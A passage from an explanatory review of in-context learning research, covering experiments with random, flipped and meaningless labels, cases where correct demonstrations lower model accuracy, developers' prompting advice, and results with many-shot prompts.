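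Because the pairing of inputs and labels mattered so little, Min and colleagues altered other parts of the prompt to find out how the demonstrations were helping. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method and by almost nothing under the channel method, which never has to produce a label. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the format, and that its knowledge of what makes a review positive, for example, comes from training.

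Their conclusion depended on the definition of learning. If learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, their results suggested that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". If it includes adapting to a format and a set of answers, and so predicting more accurately, then models do learn. They also warned, based on the stricter definition, that in-context learning may fail on a task whose rule the model has not already picked up in training.

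Two details in the paper weaken its main result. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several of the directly scored models were also barely better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels had little room to lower their scores.

### How averaging hid the effect

The reply came within months. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Yoo and colleagues reported that on one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels exceeded its accuracy with entirely wrong ones by as much as 80 points. To measure such effects across 17 datasets, they varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the score:

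score = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁, called sensitivity, is the number of points gained for each extra percentage point of correct labels. It averaged 0.309 in the paper's own set-up. At that slope, making every label wrong would lower the score by about 31 points, and making half wrong, as random labels do in a two-label task, would lower it by about 15.

Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across datasets, so the average describes few of them. Suppose nine datasets lose 1 point each from random labels and a tenth loses 30. The average loss is 3.9 points, which looks like a small general effect even though the labels are crucial for the tenth task. Yoo and colleagues also found that the datasets with sensitivity below 0.1 were the ones where the models struggled to do the task at all, so the average included cases that could not have shown an effect.

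The two papers differed in more than averaging. To get their most striking contrast, Yoo and colleagues changed the datasets and the scoring metric, and switched from channel to direct inference. The channel method, the calibration proposed by Zhao and colleagues, and a more detailed task description in the prompt each made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a typical set-up.

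A second measure asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − zero-shot score)

If a model scores 85 with correct labels, 75 with random ones and 60 zero-shot, correctly labeled demonstrations add 25 points, and 10 of those are lost when the labels are random. The ratio is 10/25, so correct pairing accounts for 40% of the benefit. The rest comes from features of the demonstrations that random labels preserve, so both papers can be partly right about the same task.

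One objection to the reply is that when one label is much more common than the others in a dataset, corrupting labels also changes how often each label appears in the prompt, and models tend to repeat frequent labels. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in such prompts, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

### Flipped and meaningless labels across model sizes

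Random labels can show that a model is sensitive to how inputs and labels are paired, but flipped labels also give it a rule to learn. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per label on six two-label datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would score 0%. A score clearly below 50% meant that the demonstrations had outweighed the ordinary meaning of the words. Flipping half the labels amounts to random labelling, so Min and colleagues' experiment roughly matches the midpoint of this one.

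The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, and many smaller models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding the meaning of labels is an ability that emerges with scale. This conclusion is a little circular, however, because they counted the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a small model on the grounds that it behaved like one.

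Large models lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels, while small models lost much more. The size a model needed to beat chance varied by task. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. On film reviews and several other datasets, even small models could beat chance.

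Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat the base PaLM-8B by 9.6%, so it was better at learning a new pairing, but the Flan-PaLM models resisted flipped labels. The fine-tuning had apparently strengthened the meaning of ordinary labels more than the ability to learn new ones. This may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002, which readily followed flipped labels, belonged to OpenAI's instruction-following family.

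*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) presents a theoretical analysis in which smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features of the task, while larger ones cover more features and are more sensitive to noise. If so, large models follow labels that contradict their training partly because of this sensitivity, which could be a drawback for users whose demonstrations contain labelling mistakes.

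### Separating task recognition from task learning

Pan and colleagues combined these manipulations in one experiment, with 16 datasets and models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. To measure task recognition, they assigned the natural labels at random, so the prompt still showed what the task was but the pairing of inputs and labels carried no information. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all description of the task. Models tended to associate even "0" with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every prompt to prevent the model from relying on such associations.

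With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, given eight demonstrations, already scored about 10 points above chance. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with model size and, in the larger models, with the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model scored as well with abstract labels as with correct natural labels. The rise was steeper for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder to learn from examples.

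These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Min and colleagues had worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion weights and 16 demonstrations, conditions under which models rely mostly on recognition. Still, random labels don't isolate recognition perfectly, because a model that learns from pairings will also learn from bad ones. The flat line in the large models could therefore reflect better recognition offset by more distraction.

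Other researchers have separated the two abilities without changing the labels. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, replaced some of the input words with unrelated ones. In one version each word always had the same substitute, so the original text was recoverable in principle. In the other the substitution was irreversible. Both versions look like nonsense, which damages recognition, but only the reversible one contains a code that a model could learn, and models did better on it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the two abilities depend on different attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). Disabling the recognition heads made the model lose track of the task, while disabling the learning heads mostly made it choose the wrong label from the right set.

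### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a favourable review when the demonstrations are labelled correctly, and 0.60 when they are labelled at random. The model is far less certain with random labels, but it still answers "positive", so its accuracy is unchanged.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. In the example, it falls from −0.05 to −0.51. They tested open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the log likelihood significantly.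 For LLaMA-2-70B, the average difference on SST-2 was 0.51, meaning the right label typically received about 1.7 times as much probability when the demonstrations were correctly labelled. Differences in accuracy were often much harder to see.

To rule out recognition, they needed a task that no model could have seen in training. They used private messages between two of the authors and had models identify who wrote each one. A model may have learned the general task of identifying authors in training, but not how these two people write. Every LLaMA-2 model beat chance and improved with more demonstrations, and the larger models did better. These results are hard to reconcile with the strict claim that models never capture the correspondence between inputs and labels.

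In the same paper, accuracy measured against the flipped rule rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing as demonstrations were added. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than natural ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for "positive". Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but did not remove the gap. Kossen and colleagues concluded that preferences from training have a lasting effect. This is what one would expect if models weigh demonstrations against prior expectations, although a model that did so ideally would eventually adopt the flipped labels. Their prompts were as long as the models allowed, so they could only infer that more demonstrations would not have closed the gap. Lower certainty also need not mean wrong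 answers, since a model that gives the flipped label a probability of 0.7 on every review follows the rule perfectly.

Another test changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations, models tended to apply whichever rule they had seen more recently. This differs from the recency bias described in the previous section, where a model repeats the last label regardless of the input.

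Kossen and colleagues also disputed the claim that small models ignore flipped labels, since the smaller models they tested did change their predictions.

### Do small models still fail?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate can't show whether models learn from the labels, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so even a model that had learned the flipped rule perfectly would score zero. The paper's accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives the percentage of SST-2 reviews to which each model gave the true label.

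| Model | 8 correct demonstrations | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the base Llama model gave the flipped label to 62.6% of the reviews. It was far from following the rule consistently, but it did so more often than the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 did in Wei and colleagues' experiments with four times as many demonstrations. Gemma-3-4B's answers hardly changed. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the 12-billion-weight Gemma followed the flipped labels less than either 8-billion-weight Llama.

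The design probably understates what these models can do. Accuracy was still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, the most tested. Every prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which supports the ordinary meaning of those labels. It may be reasonable for a model to follow that instruction over eight examples that conflict with it.

Meaningless labels involve no such conflict, and small models can now learn them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights that learn "foo" and "bar" labels from a dozen demonstrations or fewer. One of its tests shows directly that the pairing of sentences with labels matters. The researchers replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one of the opposite class but kept the label, so that "foo" now followed a complaint. In a set of prompts with six demonstrations, this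 moved the margin between the two labels by 2.87 nats, which divides the odds of the right answer by about 18. Substituting a different sentence of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. In a similar test on Llama-3.2-3B, however, changing the class moved it by only 0.23 nats.

The paper also tested flipped labels on one model family, at sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The preference for the flipped label grew with size, a trend Wei and colleagues had seen only in much larger models. Small models can still show some of this preference. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the given text, and found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights benefited from the demonstrations.

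Following a flipped rule remains harder for models than many other changes made through a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned to flip the labels of financial news, but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a new persona. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the outcome can vary even during a single model's training, with models switching back and forth between flipped and memorised labels.

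In a related experiment, *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts that imposed a new order on familiar sequences such as the months. Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion weights and a Qwen model with 27 billion made no errors when they had to move one step along the new order, while less capable models reverted to the usual one. Moving several steps caused mistakes unless the models reasoned step by step. The experiment tests redefinition rather than learning from labelled examples, but it also shows models falling back on what they learned in training, and more capable models doing so less.

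### Which claims of 2022 survive

The claim that demonstrations convey the set of possible answers has held up best. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights short descriptions of cats and dogs. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models called at most 12% of the dogs "dog", compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were five different nonsense words, four of the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". Liu takes these results as evidence that models retrieve an answer from the labels shown instead of inferring the task, but models that infer the task could also produce them. Eight "cat" labels are consistent with a rule that the answer is always "cat", and "dog" is an unlikely answer to infer from a prompt that never uses the word.

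The finding that random labels lower performance only slightly also holds on average for familiar tasks, in the models and set-ups of the time. But the strict conclusion that models don't capture the correspondence between inputs and labels is wrong, because a model couldn't identify the author of a private message, or decide which reviews are "foo", without using that correspondence. On familiar tasks, though, Min and colleagues were right that much of the competence comes from training, and results with flipped labels show how hard it can be for demonstrations to override that training.

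Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned from the labels, because models that behave differently can get the same score. A model could see demonstrations with flipped labels and then score 50% on 100 reviews, half of them favourable. It might be answering "positive" every time, in which case it has learned nothing from the flipped labels. It might be following the flipped rule on half the reviews and the ordinary meaning on the rest, in which case it has partly learned the rule. Or it might be giving the two labels nearly equal probability on every review, in which case one more demonstration may be enough to flip its answers. Comparing the probabilities for each review with those under correct labels can distinguish these cases.

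## When do correct demonstrations make a model worse?

Several studies since 2025 have found that demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy even when every label is correct. Researchers disagree about the cause, and have blamed misleading patterns in the demonstrations, copying, the added length of the prompt, and interference from an earlier task.

### Correctness and usefulness

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate two properties of a demonstration. It is correct if its label is the one that the task assigns to its input. Its usefulness is its effect on the model's mistakes:

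usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

Suppose a model mislabels 8% of new reviews with a demonstration in the prompt and 5% without it. That demonstration has a usefulness of −3 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Whether a demonstration is correct depends only on the demonstration, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the inputs the model has to label.

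The experiments in the paper swap correct demonstrations for other correct ones instead of deleting them. If accuracy falls after a swap, the new demonstrations are less useful than the old ones, but they may still be better than no demonstrations. Only accuracy below the zero-shot level shows that the whole set makes the model worse.

### Film reviews with reversed meaning

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues paired SST-2 sentences with versions edited by hand to reverse the sentiment. For example, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" changed the label from positive to negative. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, each with an instruction stating the task. The researchers replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the originals with edited versions. They repeated this 100 times with different random choices and tested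 the models on unedited sentences.

A control experiment replaced the edited sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east". These facts have no sentiment, so their labels carry no information. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Zero-shot | Original demonstrations | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
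| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Scores fell most when few of the original demonstrations were left. Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0% with half the demonstrations edited, but 80.3% with three quarters edited. Larger models usually lost less, but Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6% where Llama-2-13B kept 97.3%. The zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests a test set of only 110 sentences. Averaging over the 100 runs therefore reduces the noise from the choice of demonstrations but not from the choice of test sentences.

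The control shows that disrupting the inputs is not enough to cause losses this large. Neutral facts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 4 points, while edited sentences lowered it by 33. The contrast is weaker for Llama-2-7B, because neutral facts alone lowered its score by 14 points.

Qiu and colleagues explain the losses as a change in the evidence that the prompt provides:

evidence = (1 − m) × original demonstrations + m × edited demonstrations

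Here m is the share of the model's total weighting that falls on the edited demonstrations. It can differ from their share of the prompt, for example if the model gives more weight to the demonstrations nearest the end. As m grows, the model gives more weight to sentences in which a phrase like "can't say" reverses the sentiment, and it may start reversing the sentiment of ordinary sentences too. If the model responds more strongly to "wonderful" than to "can't", the edited demonstrations would work much like flipped labels. The paper does not measure m, so the formula is more a description of the losses than a tested mechanism. But it does predict that edited demonstrations should help when the test sentences are also edited.

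| Model, tested on edited sentences | Zero-shot | Original demonstrations | 8 of 32 edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 28.8 |

On edited sentences, 11 of the 15 models tested did better with edited demonstrations than with original ones. Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B did much worse, which the explanation does not predict.

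The column for original demonstrations is more worrying for ordinary users. These demonstrations were plain, correctly labelled film reviews, yet they pushed 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot accuracy on edited sentences. Qwen2.5-32B lost 42 points and fell well below chance, so it must have been giving the wrong label systematically. It had scored 100% on unedited sentences with the same kind of prompt, so a developer who tested only on those would not have seen the problem.

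### Irrelevant facts and numbers

For logic and arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues made a less drastic change than reversing a sentence's meaning. They added unnecessary text to the problems in the demonstrations but left the worked reasoning and answers unchanged.

The logic prompts had eight demonstrations from ProverQA, a set of puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. To clutter a demonstration, the researchers added irrelevant facts and shuffled its premises. On the hardest puzzles, cluttering all eight demonstrations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still 11 points above its zero-shot score. Gemma-4-31B did best with no demonstrations, scoring 87.3% zero-shot, 85.9% with clean demonstrations and 84.6% with cluttered ones. On the easiest puzzles,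 clutter made almost no difference to any model.

The arithmetic prompts had 16 demonstrations, some with irrelevant numbers added, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about counting them. This test covered only Llama-2 models. On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B did not get worse. On the simpler problems, Llama-2-70B lost 6 points and Llama-2-13B lost none. These results show that cluttered demonstrations can be less useful than clean ones. Without zero-shot scores for these problems, it is unclear whether cluttered demonstrations are worse than none.

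### The length of the prompt

Demonstrations also make a prompt longer, which might affect a model whatever the text contains. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and content in 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models sorted 204 Ukrainian news items into seven topics and predicted the outcomes of 196 Ukrainian court cases, also from seven options.

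Two of the models failed to give valid answers. For the other ten, demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news and 3.4 points on court cases. Part of the gain on news probably came from showing the models the expected answer format. Mistral-7B improved from 6.9% to 54.4%, but random guessing would have scored about 14%, so without demonstrations it may not have been producing the expected labels. Ovcharov cut each court-case demonstration to 300 characters, which may have made the demonstrations less helpful, since such decisions usually run to thousands of characters.

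The paper's target is the idea that demonstrations do harm by distorting the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network from which it computes its answer. Ovcharov measured how far the hidden state moved when he added demonstrations:

shift = 1 − cos(zero-shot state, few-shot state)

The shift is 0 if the two states point in the same direction. He then replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length, measured the shift again, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The difference is the shift due to the content of the demonstrations. For Llama-3.3-70B, the total shift was 0.319 and random text produced 0.252 of it, which leaves 0.067 for content. For IBM's Granite-8B, content accounted for 0.523 of a total shift of 0.610.

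Models with a larger content shift tended to gain more from demonstrations. On news, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 (p = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that the distortion account is wrong and that the relationship would be reversed without the control.

His figures do not support a reversal, because the correlation between total shift and benefit was already positive before the subtraction. He reports it as 0.20, but that is an ordinary correlation, while the one he reports for content shift is a rank correlation. The rank correlation for total shift, calculated from his published table, is about 0.42, so the control strengthened a positive relationship. Both rank correlations are based on ten models, and leaving out Granite-8B lowers the one for content shift from 0.65 to 0.50. On court cases the correlation was 0.59 and not statistically significant. The paper also states that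 length accounts for 40% to 79% of the shift, but in its table the share exceeds 40% in only three of the 12 models.

There was also very little harm to explain. With demonstrations, Llama-3.3-70B got five fewer news items right, a loss of 2.5 points, and two fewer court cases. Qwen3-14B got one fewer court case right. None of these losses was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

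Ovcharov then blocked the final token of Llama-3.3-70B's prompt from drawing on the demonstrations. The model's accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, just above the zero-shot 58.3%, and he takes this as proof that the content of the demonstrations was harmful. The rise amounts to seven more correct answers from one model, which he ran in compressed form. The block was also incomplete, because other tokens could still pick up information from the demonstrations and pass it to the final token. The result also fits poorly with his claim that this model hardly processes the content of demonstrations.

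The random-text control is still a good idea when measuring hidden states, since a longer prompt clearly changes them. But it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because random text is also less predictable and less grammatical than real demonstrations. Shuffled demonstrations would be a closer comparison.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

The best-known warning concerns reasoning models. *Explaining few-shot prompting* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, in its paper on R1, said few-shot prompts consistently degraded the model's performance and recommended describing the problem and the output format without demonstrations. But demonstrations do not always hurt R1. They greatly improved its ratings of Amazon reviews in the study described in the first section.

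One possible reason for the losses is that the worked solutions in common benchmarks were written for weaker models and are worse than what a reasoning model would produce on its own. Wang and colleagues tested this with long solutions written by R1. For each question from AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond, they retrieved solutions to the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000. One demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. Three demonstrations lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4% to 8% on GPQA. Two of the five models had been trained on R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

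One of the two problems Wang and colleagues identify is copying, where the model treats a similar question as the same question and reuses its steps. In their example, the demonstration arranges the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers that are as close as possible, and the target asks about divisibility by 22. The model reused the idea of two groups of digits that each add up to about 18. The example is weaker than it looks, because the copied step is true if the target number uses each digit once. The digits in odd positions and those in even positions must then each add up to 18 for the number to be divisible by 11.

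The other problem is that the model can fail to transfer the method. A demonstration about seating listed every forbidden pair of neighbouring seats. The target question forbade three occupied chairs in a row, so the model should have listed the forbidden triples. Instead it assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied. These examples show what can go wrong, but not how much of the overall loss each problem causes.

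To find out where the damage occurs, the researchers split the model's work into two stages. With x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the answer and D for the demonstrations:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Researchers let the model reason with a demonstration in view, then removed the demonstration before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in place, but it remained below the zero-shot level, so some of the damage must have occurred during the reasoning.

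The full remedy, Insight-to-Solve, never shows the model the worked solution and the target question together. The model first compares the two questions, then uses the comparison to extract a reusable method from the solution, and finally solves the target using only that method. An extended version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2025 and includes, for comparison, two methods that use no demonstrations.

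| Model | Zero-shot | Self-revision | Insight-to-Solve | Extended version | Majority vote of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.00 | 45.34 | 48.00 | 51.33 | 52.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.00 | 56.67 | 54.00 | 60.00 | 62.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.96 | 34.66 | 41.32 | 42.65 | 44.66 |

The remedy turned a loss into a gain, but spending more computation without any demonstrations also improved results. Solving each problem 32 times and taking the most common answer worked slightly better on AIME for all three models. Having the 14-billion-weight model revise its own answer beat the basic version of Insight-to-Solve. On GPQA, the extended version improved on zero-shot by 3 to 4 points and beat taking the most common answer for two of the three models. Running the same procedure with a solution to an unrelated problem would isolate the value of the demonstration.

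Correct demonstrations have mixed effects on newer small models. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared an instruction to solve the problem step by step with a prompt containing three correct worked solutions. They chose the solutions at random from the model's own successful attempts, so neither wrong answers nor an unfamiliar style could explain any drop in scores. They tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, and the solutions lowered the average score in 8 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs and raised it in 7.

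The effect depended on both the task and the model. All three models got worse at following detailed instructions and slightly better at multi-step tasks in simulated apps. On the competition problems in MATH500, Ministral-3-8B fell from 87.5% to 68.1%, while Gemma-4-E4B rose from 67.7% to 77.9%. Gemma had more to gain than Ministral because it often failed to present its answer in the required format, a problem that three correctly formatted solutions may have helped to fix.

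Correct demonstrations can also make models that take images less accurate. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that 64 correctly labelled pictures cut the accuracy of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B from 94% to 38%. The paper also reports losses in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Interference from an earlier task

In a long conversation, the prompt may include correct demonstrations of a task the user has finished with. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) studied this case by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on number problems. Each demonstration paired two input numbers with the output of a hidden function. The first demonstrations in a prompt came from a linear function, which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs. The later ones came from a quadratic function,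 which squares the inputs before adding them. The model then had to predict an output of the quadratic function.

The prediction got worse with more linear demonstrations and better with more quadratic ones, though each additional quadratic one helped less. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic function came first. But when there were very few quadratic demonstrations, a few linear ones reduced the error, so demonstrations of the wrong task can still provide some useful information.

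The models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic, while those trained on both in random order recovered least. None of the models had been trained on prompts that switched functions partway through. Language models, by contrast, are trained on plenty of text that changes subject, and Kossen and colleagues found that they tended to follow the more recent rule when the labels flipped partway through a prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that interference can happen than of how strong it is in ordinary use.

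Rød and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues on Vicuna-13B, a chat model. The researchers chose eight short stories for which the model answered every question correctly when it saw each story separately, so its score could not rise. When all eight stories were in one prompt, it answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but dropping the oldest ones kept accuracy steady.

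### Telling the causes apart

Each proposed cause predicts a different result when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest of the experiment the same.

| Proposed cause | Change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading evidence | Test on inputs of the same kind as the demonstrations | The loss disappears or becomes a gain |
| Copying | Use equally correct demonstrations that look less like the test input | The loss shrinks |
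| Prompt length | Replace the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length | The loss remains |
| Earlier task | Replace only that task's demonstrations with unrelated text | The loss shrinks |

Prompt length can't explain the losses on film reviews, because the original and edited prompts both contained 32 short sentences. Length may have contributed to Wang and colleagues' results, where each additional solution also made the prompt much longer. Ovcharov ran a control with random text, but he measured hidden states rather than accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether length contributed.

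Misleading evidence and copying are harder to tell apart. Suppose a prompt labels "I can say that this film is wonderful" as positive, and the model gives the same label to "I can't say that this film is wonderful". It may have inferred that "wonderful" decides the answer, or it may have copied the label of the most similar sentence. Under either explanation, demonstrations should help when the test sentences are of the same kind as those in the prompt.

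Experiments that vary similarity only partly show whether copying causes the harm. When Qiu and colleagues made the edited demonstrations look less like the originals, small numbers of them did less damage. Copying would explain this, but a model might also treat a less similar sentence as weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues retrieved similar solutions instead of choosing them at random, and Ministral's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. This also suggests copying, but the retrieved solutions came from a pool that left out every problem the model always solved, so they differed from the random ones in difficulty as well as similarity.

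A single rule still fits the whole prompt when the evidence is misleading, but not when the prompt begins with an earlier task. In Qiu and colleagues' prompts, the label on every film review, edited or not, matches its ordinary sentiment, so a model that reads the reviews carefully has no conflict to resolve. In Rød and colleagues' prompts, no single linear or quadratic function fits both halves, so the model has to disregard the first half.

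### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini and now a legacy document, repeats the company's advice to start zero-shot and recommends demonstrations only for outputs with complex requirements. It also warns that demonstrations that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, which suggests GPT-5.5 as the default model, still presents demonstrations as a way to steer a model towards a new task.

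Other developers are more enthusiastic. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls demonstrations one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. Rijo reports that, as of September 2026, the company recommended using three to five. An earlier version of the guidance also said that more demonstrations meant better performance. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends them too, but always with clear instructions, and an older copy of the page warned that too many could make a model overfit (follow them too closely).

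This advice conflicts with the research less than it seems to. The developers mostly recommend demonstrations for controlling the form of an answer, while demonstrations made reasoning models worse on hard problems that required a new line of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all advise varying the demonstrations, and Anthropic's stated reason is to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. The film-review results support varying them. Replacing eight of the 32 ordinary reviews with edited ones raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on edited sentences from 37.3% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at 100%.

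## Do more demonstrations make in-context learning more reliable?

GPT-3's context window seldom had room for more than 100 demonstrations, so users had to pick a few without knowing which would work well. By the end of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 could take 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take two million. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, calculated that 128,000 tokens can hold about 5,400 demonstrations from Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. Putting a whole dataset in the prompt might remove much of the instability that comes from choosing demonstrations. But it might also be more text than the model can use well, and every extra demonstration adds to the cost of a query.

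### Results with hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to thousands of demonstrations. More demonstrations generally improved its results, including on tasks other than classification. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) points out that the best number of demonstrations was often below the maximum the model could take.

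One of their tests used strings of 20 zeros and ones, and the model had to state at each digit whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* and confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with more demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, it got the whole sequence right about 20% of the time. Guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts, so the demonstrations clearly helped, but about 80% of the answers still contained a mistake.

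*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for smaller open models on five classification datasets, averaged over ten random draws of demonstrations. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points for a version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token window. The table compares that version's best accuracy, in per cent, with that of the original Llama-2, whose window holds about 4,000 tokens.

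| Dataset | Number of labels | 4,000-token window | 80,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| TREC, finer types | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 |
| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 |

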